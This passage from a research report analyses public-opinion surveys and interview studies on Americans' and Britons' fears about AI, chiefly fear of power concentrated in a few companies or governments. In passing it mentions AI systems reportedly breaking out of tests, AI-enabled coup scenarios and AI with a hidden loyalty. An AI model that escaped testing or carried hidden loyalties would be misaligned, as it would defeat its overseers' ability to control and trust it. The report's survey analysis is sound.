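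Indifference is one explanation, and the one Jain's title suggests, but helplessness would produce the same figures. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch told the Associated Press. People who feel that way have little reason to name AI when asked what politicians should deal with, however bad they expect AI to be.

The Fox poll of June 2026 shows a similar contrast on company power. Given two answers to choose from, 52 per cent of its voters picked Big Tech as the greater threat to the country, but few mentioned anything similar when they described their feelings about AI. Fourteen per cent called it innovative or helpful, 14 per cent called it a bad idea, 5 per cent mentioned jobs and 3 per cent mentioned the potential for abuse. Fox lists no category for the power of the companies. Asking people how they feel brings out moods more than accounts of who is to blame,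 so the lack of such answers is weaker evidence of low concern than it may seem.

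## How the fear ranks when people choose among many AI risks

A long list of dangers lets respondents compare them, whereas people asked about only one can call it serious without weighing it against anything else. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI for the website Clearer Thinking, and concentration of power came fifth. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes the method and results. The survey is one of the few with a separate item on concentration of power, defined much as experts define it.

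### Sixteen concerns, rated one at a time

Travis M. compiled the list mainly by searching the internet for worries that people express about AI. The participants were an opt-in sample recruited through Positly, an online platform. They rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns appeared one at a time in random order, which spreads any effect of tiredness evenly over the list. Concentration of power was defined as the risk that a few individuals, corporations or governments "could gain disproportionate control over society" by monopolising advanced AI and its benefits.

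Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, AI used for authoritarian control, and job loss. Autonomous weapons ranked just below concentration of power, followed by ceding more and more control to AIs. Inequality was eleventh, and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking) was thirteenth. The possibility that AI systems might suffer came last by a wide margin.

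Travis M. shows the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, in a chart. A reader who commented on the study put them at 3.20 for misinformation, 3.11 for scams, 3.05 for authoritarian control, 2.80 for job loss and 2.74 for concentration of power. The same reader put the concerns ranked seventh to twelfth between about 2.5 and 2.7, so the nine concerns ranked fourth to twelfth differed by only about 0.3 of a point.

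### How firm fifth place is

Travis M. gives each average a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance error, and warns against reading much into the order of neighbouring concerns when their intervals overlap.

The study's other results are enough to estimate the width of these intervals. Three-quarters of the participants had an average rating above 2 across the 16 concerns, and the median was 2.63. If participants' averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.9. Given how strongly the concerns correlate, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 for the ratings of any one concern. The margin of error for a concern's average rating is then 1.96 × 1.3/√403, or about 0.13, which gives a range of 2.61 to 2.87 for concentration of power and 2.67 to 2.93 for job loss. Another 403 people from the same platform could easily have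 ranked concentration of power above job loss, or below autonomous weapons.

The difference between two concerns can still be statistically significant when their intervals overlap. The same people rated both concerns, and those who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too, so some of the chance error cancels out. For two concerns with standard deviation s and correlation r, rated by the same n people, the margin on the difference is 1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r)/n). With the study's average correlation of 0.48, this is again about 0.13. The gap of 0.06 between job loss and concentration of power is well inside that margin, and the gap of 0.31 between authoritarian control and concentration of power is well outside it. The study is therefore good evidence that its participants worried more about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control than about concentration of power. Its results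 are too imprecise to rank concentration of power against job loss or several of the concerns below it.

Nearly three-quarters of the participants also reported at least moderate knowledge of AI, and a random sample of Americans might have ranked the list differently.

### People who worry about everything

Every pair of concerns in the study correlated positively. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain the pattern of answers. One factor accounted for about half of the variance. If 16 items all correlated at exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51 per cent, so the result is about what one would expect if a general level of worry about AI affected all the answers equally.

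A participant who gave concentration of power a 4 was therefore also likely to give a high score to plagiarism or low-quality AI content. Concentration of power averaged 2.74, only about a tenth of a point above the median participant's average of 2.63 across all 16 concerns. Reporting the 2.74 alone as "moderate concern about concentrated power" would mostly describe how Americans on this platform felt about AI in general.

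A much larger survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had similar results. The second wave of its Pulse survey questioned about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Half of them rated their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. People who agreed with a statement about severe danger from AI also tended to agree with one about everyday harms such as biased algorithms and lost privacy. Average agreement with the statement about everyday harms was 1.4, but it was 1.0 for a version that put those harms ahead of more speculative ones. Some people who shared the worry apparently did not want to rank it above the others, so asking people to rank AI risks may force a choice on those who are uneasy about all of them.

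Besides general worry, political views are linked to some particular concerns. In the Clearer Thinking study, more conservative participants were less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Travis M. found no correlation stronger than 0.15 in either direction between conservatism and any of the other 14 concerns, including concentration of power. Even the link with inequality is modest, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variance. But the pattern matches the party gaps in the ABC News and CBS News polls, which were wide on inequality and narrow on whether AI companies want more power.

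### Whether a longer description raises the fear

As part of the study, Travis M. randomly assigned 200 participants to read only a sentence on each concern and 203 to read the same sentence plus a longer description with examples. Those who read the longer description of concentration of power were asked to imagine a workforce of a billion that would do anything they wanted, and told that a few companies' AIs might come to resemble such a workforce, with the abilities of an Einstein or a Turing.

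Average concern across the list was 0.14 higher among people who read the longer texts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully raise concern, and finds this reassuring for surveys that give respondents long explanations.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data allow. If people's averages have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of this size is about 0.18. The true effect could therefore range from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.3, which would be as large as the gap between concentration of power and authoritarian control. The 0.14 is also an average over 16 texts, so the description of the billion workers might have alarmed people while the one on plagiarism had no effect. Both groups also read the same one-sentence definition, so the experiment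 tested the effect of extra detail, not of a different account of who is to blame.

### One fear under several names

Several items on the Clearer Thinking list overlap with concentration of power.

| Place | Concern | Who has or gains control, in the wording participants read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | "Regimes or powerful entities" that use AI to watch, manipulate and suppress people |
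| 5 | Concentration of power | A small number of individuals, corporations or governments |
| 7 | Ceding control to AIs | Automated systems, as people make fewer decisions |
| 11 | Inequality | Wealthy or influential parties, who receive most of the gains |
| 13 | Superintelligence | The AI; in the longer text, possibly one person who controls it |

A participant who feared that a president would use AI to rule without consent could express that fear under either authoritarian control or concentration of power, since both definitions cover governments. If she feared the owners of AI companies, the longer text on inequality would also fit, because it describes workers' lost wages going to those companies' investors and owners. The longer text on superintelligence suggests that one person who controlled such an AI might be able to control the entire world, then turns to the scarier possibility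 that nobody could control it.

When people pick three risks from a list, overlapping items split the vote. Participants in this study rated every item, so a high rating for one did not limit how they could rate the others. Dividing a fear into two items can still lower its rank. For example, if Ann rates authoritarian control at 4 and concentration of power at 2, and Ben does the reverse, both items average 3 and rank below an item that each of them rates at 3.5. If the list had a single item on people using AI to dominate society, Ann and Ben might both rate it at 4, and it would rank first even though neither was more worried.

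In the study, the midpoint between the average ratings for authoritarian control and concentration of power is about 2.9. A single item combining the two would have ranked third with that score. If participants had rated the combined item as highly as whichever of the two risks worried them more, it might have ranked above misinformation.

But misinformation and scams are both kinds of deception, and combining them would raise their rank too. The fear of losing control to AI is also split between superintelligence, ceding control and perhaps autonomous weapons. There is no neutral way to divide the subject, so a concern's rank partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the list.

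Participants may also see authoritarian control and concentration of power as different fears. The longer text for authoritarian control describes facial recognition cameras and software that reads private messages, and its example is an arrest at a stadium in China. An American could give it a 4 while thinking of a foreign government that was already in power, which would make the fear closer to misuse than to a takeover at home. A correlation between the two items far above the average correlation of 0.48 would suggest that people treat them as one worry.

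The ranking also depends on which risks the list left out. Travis M. names several missing worries that became more common during the study, including pollution and water use by data centres, children's access to inappropriate content and the collapse of an AI investment bubble. Some of these could have ranked high. In EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a report on a poll by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 72 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. If an item like that had come second or third, concentration of power would have dropped to sixth even if people were just as worried about it.

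### Corporate power on a list about technology

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) used a longer list and a larger sample, but asked about technology in general. YouGov asked 2,177 adult US citizens how concerned they were about technology's effects on various parts of life, between 18 February and 1 March. Each person saw a random 15 of the 25 effects, so about 1,300 people rated each one.

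Forty-two per cent were very concerned about corporate power, and another 28 per cent were somewhat concerned. The combined 70 per cent is almost the same as the share in the Little Tech survey who said large technology companies have too much power. But more people were very concerned about several other risks on YouGov's list: 63 per cent about misinformation, 54 per cent about personal privacy, and 50 per cent each about government surveillance and children's development.

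Corporate power ranked eighth of the 25 items by the share of people who were very concerned. It drops to joint tenth when those who were somewhat concerned are included, because more people gave that answer for national security and mental health. The margin of error for each item is about 3.6 points, after accounting for weighting and the smaller number of people who saw each one. Corporate power is therefore statistically tied with elections (43 per cent), national security (41 per cent) and attention span (40 per cent), but clearly behind government surveillance.

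Respondents may have found corporate power harder to judge than the leading items. Ten per cent were unsure how concerned they were about it, compared with 4 per cent for privacy and 6 per cent for misinformation. Many were probably also thinking of something other than AI. In the same survey, 53 per cent thought social media had harmed society and 43 per cent thought AI had, according to YouGov's summary. Someone who worries about corporate power because of Facebook's hold over advertising or news would count among the 42 per cent.

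As in the Clearer Thinking study, people worried less about money than about power. Only 27 per cent were very concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality, 15 points fewer than for corporate power. The parties also differed on inequality, with 70 per cent of Democrats and 44 per cent of Republicans at least somewhat concerned.

Government surveillance outranked corporate power on this list, but voters in the June 2026 Fox poll chose Big Tech over big government as the greater threat. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because YouGov named a specific thing that governments do with technology, which is easier to picture than a company's power, while Fox asked about big government as a whole. Together, the results suggest that whether people fear companies or the state more depends on which examples come to mind.

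### Twenty harms chosen by an AI company

The largest survey of this kind comes from Anthropic, one of the companies it concerns. For its first Public Record survey (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov interviewed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms from AI, flagged those they felt personally concerned by, and then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

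By that count, 64 per cent worried about job loss, which came first in every state. Next came cognitive dependency (people who lean on AI becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56 per cent and misinformation at 52 per cent. Anthropic adds that people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, a news report on the survey, a rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last of the 20, at 27 per cent.

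Anthropic's text names only seven of the 20 harms, and control by a small group is not one of them. It is unclear from the text whether the other 13 include it. If they do, it must have worried between 27 and 50 per cent of respondents, because Anthropic reports that the last-placed harm worried 27 per cent and that most respondents were "not worried" about all but three of the harms. If they do not, the survey cannot show how this fear compares with job loss, even though its sample of 52,000 reduces chance error to 0.6 points.

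Anthropic uses the results to support its own policy proposals, but some of the findings are awkward for the company, which makes them easier to believe. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. By comparison, 19 per cent trusted state and local government, 20 per cent the federal government, 20 per cent international bodies and 43 per cent independent experts. The choice of harms deserves more suspicion than the percentages, because readers can check a published figure against other polls but may never notice that the survey left out a harm.

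The low trust in AI companies doesn't show that people expect those companies to take over, since respondents may just think they are careless. The wording of the question also affects which institutions people trust most. In YouGov's technology poll, 47 per cent trusted technology companies at least somewhat "to use technology responsibly", compared with 37 per cent for the US government. The military did better than either, at 58 per cent, although AI-enabled coup scenarios depend on whom AI-equipped armed forces would obey. People seem more willing to trust a company to run a service than to decide how AI develops.

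The wording of Anthropic's question may also lower the ranking of fears about society as a whole. If respondents took "personally concerned" to mean concerned for their own lives, many would have passed over a danger to the country. In the Clearer Thinking study, before participants saw the list, 35 per cent expressed high concern about AI's effects on their own lives and 55 per cent about its effects on society. Forty-three per cent were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4 per cent were more concerned for themselves. Concentration of power is mainly a danger to society, so it will probably rank lower when a question brings to mind people's own jobs or thinking.

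Job loss ranked very differently from list to list. It came first of Anthropic's 20 harms and fourth of Clearer Thinking's 16, but the job market was only joint fifteenth of 25 on YouGov's list, well below corporate power. Yet similar shares of respondents worried about it in two of these surveys, 64 per cent in Anthropic's and 62 per cent in YouGov's, counting both "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned". Its rank differed between the two because concern about the other harms did. For example, 84 per cent of YouGov's respondents had some concern about misinformation, compared with 52 per cent of Anthropic's. YouGov's respondents had to rate each effect they saw, while Anthropic's could leave a harm unflagged.

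Worry about jobs has probably also grown since the October 2025 study. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2026, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). If people rated the 16 concerns again today, job loss might score clearly higher than concentration of power. Fear of concentrated power could have grown too, but no comparable series of surveys tracks it.

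Like the September CBS News poll, these surveys found that people fear what others will do with AI more than what AI will do by itself. Scams and authoritarian control far outranked superintelligence in the Clearer Thinking study, and criminal use and surveillance outranked rogue AI in Anthropic's. Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll found 73 per cent concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but the university's computing specialist Brian O'Neill concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. In one respect, the public's fear is closer to the fear of concentrated power than to the fear of runaway AI, because it is about what humans will do. But the humans in these answers are mostly swindlers, propagandists and spies, most of whom could do harm without ruling anyone.

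### AI beside every other public worry

Someone can rank concentration of power high among AI risks and still rarely think about AI. In Pulse, the Rethink Priorities survey, 37 per cent of US adults worried about AI's effects "only a little bit", 19 per cent "not at all" and 29 per cent "a fair amount". Those figures had barely moved since the summer of 2024, though worry had risen modestly since 2023. They show much less worry than the Clearer Thinking results, probably because Rethink Priorities adjusted its sample to match the whole adult population and asked about worry without taking people through 16 dangers. Pulse measured worry about AI by itself, so it does not show where AI would rank among national problems.

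Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Respondents ranked AI low among issues of public interest, but they expected it to make almost everything they cared about worse. Sixty per cent were concerned that AI would replace human relationships, and 57 per cent that it would cause mass unemployment. The foundation concludes that concern about AI is about to become mainstream, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it campaigns to make responsible AI a public priority. A more cautious conclusion is that people attach their worries about AI to issues they already cared about.

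A follow-up in Sweden supports this reading. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that worked with Seismic, reports that Swedes see war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and expect AI to worsen both. They were most pessimistic about its effect on disinformation and unemployment, and also expected it to harm elections and trust in democracy. They viewed AI more negatively than people in the five countries Seismic had surveyed the year before. A Swede who feared that a few people would use AI to escape democratic control might well name democracy as the problem without mentioning AI.

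By 2026, some lists ranked AI much higher. A Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries found that just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media (2026). The time frame probably raised AI's ranking, since people expect AI to matter more in five years than now. "AI development" is also vague, and a respondent in Nigeria or Poland could choose it because she feared her country would fall behind. The result differs from *The Argument*'s poll, in which 6 per cent of American voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, at least partly because worrying about the future is different from deciding how to vote.

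The newest ranking of fears of every kind comes from Chapman University in California, in a national survey from the spring of 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" was the third most common fear and AI "hurting the economy" the seventh, both above climate change and cyberterrorism. AI hurting the environment came just below high medical bills, which were eighteenth, and AI replacing people at work was also in the top 25. This was the first year that any fear about AI reached the top ten.

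Some of that rise may come from a change in the list of questions. The alphabetical list in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has only one entry under artificial intelligence, about AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2 per cent. In 2026 the researchers also asked about AI's effects on politics, the economy, the environment and relationships. Americans may have been just as afraid of AI harming politics a year earlier, when the survey had no question about it. The extra questions gave AI more chances to rank near the top, and the one that did was not the question about work.

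Of the items in Chapman's 2026 results, the political one comes closest to concentration of power, but it is ambiguous. AI could harm the political process through fake videos of candidates, automated propaganda from abroad, or AI company owners gaining power over elected officials. Only the last is close to what experts mean by concentration of power. Misinformation ranks at or near the top of the other lists, which suggests that many respondents were thinking of fake content.

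Corrupt government officials have been the most common fear in Chapman University's survey of Americans for more than a decade. In 2025, 69.1 per cent of Americans were afraid or very afraid of them, 10 points more than for any other item. In *Key Findings Survey of America Fears 2025* (2025), the sociologist Steven Pfaff attributes this to a perception that money has distorted the political process, and notes that majorities across party lines share the fear. Americans who worry that rich owners of AI will buy control of the state can already call this corruption, so a survey that lists "corrupt officials" and "AI" as separate items will count many of them under the first.

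## What people say about control of AI in their own words

An American who expects AI's owners to buy the government can say so in an interview, instead of choosing between "corrupt officials" and "AI" on a list. Someone must then assign the answer to a category, and the largest study of this kind has no category for this concern.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries, all users of the company's AI assistant, Claude. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited every account holder to talk to a version of Claude that asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. It first asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in any way "contrary to your vision or what you value". Anthropic then used Claude to sort the replies into categories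 of concern.

### Where Anthropic put the fear of a powerful few

Unreliable output was the most common concern, at 26.7 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3 per cent and autonomy and agency at 21.9 per cent. Existential risk, which covers AI becoming uncontrollable or threatening extinction, was the least common of the 13 main categories at 6.7 per cent. One interview could count in several categories. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, though about 11 per cent raised none.

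A fear of control by a small group could have fallen under at least four of these categories. Jobs and the economy includes economic inequality. Surveillance and privacy (13.1 per cent) includes "authoritarian control". Governance (14.7 per cent) covers missing laws, unclear liability and "insufficient democratic oversight". Autonomy and agency includes "forced AI adoption", which implies that some person or organisation is forcing it. Outside the main 13 categories, a smaller one for democracy and political integrity has 3 per cent.

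Adding these shares together wouldn't show how many people fear control by a powerful few, because it would count some people several times. No single share measures that fear either, because many people in each category had something else in mind. For example, Anthropic illustrates the autonomy category with a student in Japan who felt that Claude was "drawing the line" and whose own words no longer felt like a personal opinion. The student was worried about control over their own mind. The study therefore has no figure for fear of a powerful few, though it has one for fear of runaway AI. Anthropic could produce the missing figure by sorting the same transcripts again with a category for it.

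Listing a concern in a survey can greatly increase how many people report it. Only 3 per cent of Claude users raised concerns about democracy in their own words, but AI harming the political process was the third most common fear of any kind in Chapman University's 2026 survey, which named it. The Claude users came from around the world, while Chapman surveyed American adults, but that difference alone is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

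In Anthropic's comparison of regions, governance came up in 18 per cent of interviews in North America, 19 per cent in Oceania and 12 per cent in East Asia. Surveillance and privacy came up in 17 per cent in Western Europe and 7 per cent in East Asia. Anthropic concludes that "the West worries about who owns and controls AI", while East Asians worry more about what using it does to them personally. The figures fit the claim about East Asians, who more often mentioned declining mental skills and loss of meaning. The categories don't fully support the claim about the West, because neither governance nor surveillance is defined by ownership. The Western European surveillance figure would include, for example, a German who worries that a chatbot will leak her medical records.

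The respondents were also people who found Claude useful enough to keep using it. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that asking about hopes first may have led people to focus on the positives. A more awkward problem is that Anthropic is one of the companies whose power respondents might fear, and its own product both held the conversations and sorted the answers. Some people probably soften their criticism of a company when talking to its assistant. And if Claude tends to classify "these companies will run everything" as a remark about regulation, it will do so throughout the 80,508 interviews. In a random sample of that size, chance error on the governance share would be only about 0.2 percentage points, so a consistent sorting error could easily be larger.

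### How the opening question steers the answers

In April 2026, YouGov used its own AI interviewer to question 1,184 American adults. It first asked what they would want to tell the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies if they could speak to them directly. Each conversation had at most 12 questions. The participants had opted in, and YouGov warns that they do not represent the country.

This opening is likely to encourage complaints about company power, because it introduces the companies' leaders before people have said anything. Of the participants, 32 per cent discussed corporate responsibility and trust, but only 19 per cent discussed "governance, regulation and power", and that theme includes people who only wanted independent oversight. Everyday use was by far the most common subject, at 63 per cent.

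YouGov asked 1,263 British adults the same question in the same fortnight, and 27 per cent of them discussed "regulation, governance, and corporate power". The British may be more concerned about this than Americans, but the British theme also includes the influence of large companies. In the American analysis, much of that discussion could fall under corporate responsibility. One American woman wanted strict regulation with no involvement from AI's owners, because she did not trust them "to make decisions not influenced by profits". YouGov quotes her under corporate responsibility, although she was talking about who should govern AI.

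The polling firm Civiqs asked members of its US online panel a narrower question: "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) analyses 4,565 typed answers, which staff sorted with the help of AI. Unlike Anthropic and YouGov, Civiqs gave each answer only one theme, the one the respondent expressed most strongly. An answer mostly about scams that ended with a line about billionaires would count only under scams.

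Civiqs's percentages are shares of the people who gave a reason, since the 11 themes add up to 100 per cent. Civiqs describes them as shares of Americans, but it left out people who thought AI was safe or who seemed unsure. The word "unsafe" probably also affected the answers, because people use it more readily for a faulty product or a fraud than for a company with too much influence in Washington. Misinformation and mistakes came first, at 21 per cent.

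| Study | Who answered | Nearest category to concentration of power | Nearest category to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | Governance, 14.7% | Existential risk, 6.7% |
| YouGov, United States | 1,184 opt-in adults | Governance, regulation and power, 19% | Long-term existential risk, 20% |
| YouGov, Britain | 1,263 opt-in adults | Regulation, governance and corporate power, 27% | Safety and catastrophic risk, 26% |
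| Civiqs | 4,565 answers from US panel members | Lack of control and regulation, 12% | AI becoming autonomous, 8% |

The figures in the last two columns can't show which of the two fears is more common, because a person who wants laws to stop AI from escaping human control could be counted in either column, or in both where the researchers allowed several themes. YouGov's existential categories are also broader than Anthropic's. The American one covers AI "changing power dynamics" as well as escaping control, and the British one includes military use.

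In YouGov's American interviews, about 237 people mentioned these catastrophic risks a total of 1,383 times, or nearly six times each on average. Some of that repetition may be due to the interviewer, which adapted each question to the previous answer.

### Five accounts of who is to blame

The quotations show what people think is happening better than the totals do. None of these researchers sorted answers by whom people blamed, so the grouping into five frames below is this report's own. The quotations can't show how common each frame is, because the researchers chose which answers to publish and presumably preferred the vivid ones.

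| Frame | Culprit | Who is harmed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few rich owners | Billionaires and the companies they run | Everyone outside the companies | Government or non-profit ownership |
| The watching state | Police, security services and armed forces | Citizens and their rights | Limits on surveillance, or a company that refuses to help |
| Employers over workers | Executives who cut staff | Workers and job seekers | A levy on AI firms to fund a basic income |
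| A rigged economy | A system that favours people at the top | People without money or the right education | A different economic system, or none offered |
| No public say | Whoever decides without asking | The public | A voice in decisions, or a regulator that people trust |

A young man in Scotland gave YouGov the clearest example of the first frame. He thought AI was "too powerful to be in the hands of a wealthy few" and wanted the government or a strictly regulated non-profit organisation to control it. He argued that AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons, which nobody would let a private company own. He was worried about the damage AI could do as well as who would be in charge of it. Giving control to the government, however, would alarm people who fear what a government could do with AI.

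Some people's fear of rich owners may be dislike of one particular owner. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, reports spoken answers from 1,087 American adults, including answers to a question about Elon Musk's ownership of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Fifteen per cent had a strongly negative view. Slingshot found that people's opinions depended more on how they already felt about Musk than on the product. Most participants also knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. Experts who worry about concentration of power object to anyone having Musk's position, however likeable, and an answer about Musk does not show whether the speaker would agree.

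In the second frame, people worry that the state will misuse AI. In YouGov's interviews about AI's effects over the next ten years, a British woman expected AI to become embedded in defence and law enforcement, "possibly eroding our civil rights". Civiqs respondents also worried that governments would use AI for propaganda, which Civiqs grouped with scams and hacking as malicious use.

Slingshot's participants were especially opposed to AI surveillance of Americans, but the question had primed them to be. It described how Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and how the Department of War had then blacklisted the company. Many praised the refusal, and a 27-year-old Democrat in Ohio said that Anthropic "should get a medal". People who see the issue this way can regard a private company as protecting the public,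 rather than as the threat it is in the first frame.

The next question told participants that the military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. This time a plurality expressed support. Slingshot attributes the change to moving from an abstract question to a specific one. It could also reflect whom the AI would be used against, since the surveillance was of Americans and the targets were abroad. The coup scenarios that experts describe depend on a government using its military's AI against its own people, and someone who supports using it against a foreign enemy may never have considered that.

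The Foundation for American Innovation reports that young Americans in focus groups for *The New York Times* worried that AI is shifting power and control from workers and job seekers like them to companies and employers. AlterNet's *Furious young Americans declare Trump job market a 'scam'* describes what may be one of these groups, made up of 12 white-collar job seekers. The word "scam" came from a health care worker in Georgia. A dozen people looking for work in a bad market are weak evidence about young Americans in general, because they have a particular reason to feel powerless.

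Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports a related pattern in a much larger group. Users worried more about losing their jobs to AI if they were early in their careers, if AI could readily take over their work, or if they were among those whose work AI speeds up most. People in the last group may have noticed that when a tool makes them faster, their employer has a reason to employ fewer of them.

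That comes close to the first step of gradual disempowerment. But people who see it this way tend to assume that the rest of the economy won't change. A British man told YouGov that executives are keen to cut wage bills but rarely consider what happens to their profits when much of the population loses its income. He was assuming that companies will still need customers, a constraint that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

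Another man in the same interviews wanted a "significant levy" on AI firms to pay for a universal basic income. YouGov had introduced the conversation as a follow-up to a question about taxing work done by AI, which must have made this idea easier to think of.

People who see the economy as rigged can expect AI to make it more unfair without blaming any particular boss or supposing that anyone will gain a new kind of power. Young and Mendez, writing for the polling firm Ipsos in *America's AI Angst*, say that most Americans already feel the economy is "rigged to advantage the rich and powerful", and that a technology that replaces labour adds to their anxiety. They offer this as an explanation of poll results, so the quoted words are theirs, not those of respondents. A British man put a similar thought more concretely when he told YouGov that AI jobs "are not those that a working class person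 can get".

In the last frame, people object to being left out of decisions, often without naming a villain. An American woman told YouGov that she did not want people such as Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "determining how my government should act". Her answer also fits the first frame because she named villains, but her complaint was about who gets to decide. "That's for me to decide", she said, and then extended the right to society as a whole. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) puts "Who decides the rules for AI?" first in a list of questions that people have about AI. The company doesn't say how many people asked it.

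Much of the British evidence for this frame comes from organisations that promote public involvement. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that 60 per cent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh. Morgan Currie, a lecturer there, says that people in her own research repeatedly ask for a say in the technologies that affect them, and she contrasts their hopes with the narrow visions of "foreign-owned Big Tech". Concern about foreign ownership is missing from the American material, where the powerful companies are domestic. Currie was speaking about a meeting that the University of Edinburgh (2026) held in March with 99 representatives of Scottish and UK public life. They were not randomly chosen citizens, and people who spend their careers in public bodies may care more than most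 about who is consulted.

People can want a say over AI without wanting to be in charge of it. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) drew on a survey of 2,911 UK adults and five focus groups. A summary by its publisher, Diffusion, describes people as wanting clear rules, a fair deal and "someone in charge who's on their side". A powerful regulator would satisfy that wish, and a powerful leader whom people trusted might too. Experts who fear concentration of power would want to know what happens when the person in charge stops being on the public's side.

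Some answers don't fit any of the five frames. One respondent told Civiqs that AI "is manipulated by the programmers writing the code", and 7 per cent of answers were counted under bias. Most of these people were worried about slanted or prejudiced output rather than a seizure of power. But those who suspect programmers of deliberately inserting a political agenda fear something like the hidden loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Another respondent asked who was "monitoring the experts" who write the software. That person wanted a check on the developers but did not accuse them of anything.

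### People controlling AI, or AI controlling people

Some people distinguish on their own between the danger from AI itself and the danger from the people who control it. One respondent told Civiqs that AI itself was not frightening, but added, "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". Another called the technology benign and blamed "humans with bad intentions". A third expected a superintelligence that people could not control, so that "instead of serving us, we will serve it". Many others who worried about AI itself mentioned the *Terminator* films or Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in them.

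Civiqs gave each answer a single theme, so its shares can be added without counting anyone twice. The themes "malicious use" and "lack of control and regulation" together make up 26 per cent of the answers, compared with 8 per cent for autonomous AI. This agrees with the surveys in which people feared what others would do with AI more than what AI would do by itself. But "control" in the second of these themes mostly means safety checks on careless, profit-seeking companies, so perhaps only a few of the people in that 26 per cent were thinking about who would rule.

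Other people don't separate the two dangers. The American woman who objected to Musk and Altman had just said that AI was already beginning to write its own code. She may have felt that ordinary people were losing control of everything at once, and not cared whether machines or billionaires gained it. Or she may have meant that AI which improves itself will make its owners more powerful, which is close to what Davidson and his colleagues argue. Her quoted words don't show which she meant, but an interviewer could find out by asking whether she would worry less if AI did exactly what its owners told it to do.

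A few of Slingshot's participants suggested a third possibility, remarking that even the people building AI do not seem to feel in control of it. If so, the owners could have great power over the public without being able to control their own systems. Coup plotters would be in the same position if their AI only appeared to obey them.

Learning about AI may change which danger people see. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, describes a People's Panel whose members learned about AI and then wrote recommendations. Learning that a generative AI system is a model trained on data its creator selected, and not the equivalent of a living human agent, made them more hopeful. AI came to seem "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield".

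That lesson would reasonably calm fears that AI will take over by itself, although news of AI systems breaking out of tests has since made it harder to teach. It should do less to calm fear of the people who own AI, because somebody else can also use a tool whose creator chooses its data. In its account, the foundation stresses what the panel members could do with AI themselves, which may be why learning more left them hopeful.

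None of the quotations that YouGov and Civiqs selected describes a small group using AI to seize the state, but two people in these studies came close to the reasoning behind that fear. In Anthropic's interviews, someone in the United Kingdom observed that a human currently has to decide to harm another person, and added, "Remove that, and humans can sleep better despite doing more harm." A British man told YouGov that the country's small military could use AI to act without human decisions, so that the public might never learn why something had happened and would have "no opportunity to object". Both noticed that taking people out of the chain of command removes a check on those who give the orders, but neither said who might take advantage of this. Anthropic placed the first remark under malicious use, and YouGov listed the second among "other impacts".

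## Comparisons of experts and the public

Some experts describe an AI-enabled coup, but most of those surveyed have other dangers in mind. How far apart experts and the public seem depends largely on which kinds of experts answer and whether the question mentions a coup.

### How 272 specialists rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The 272 panel members came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They first gave ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November, the researchers showed them charts of the panel's ratings and other members' anonymous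 comments, and let them revise their answers.

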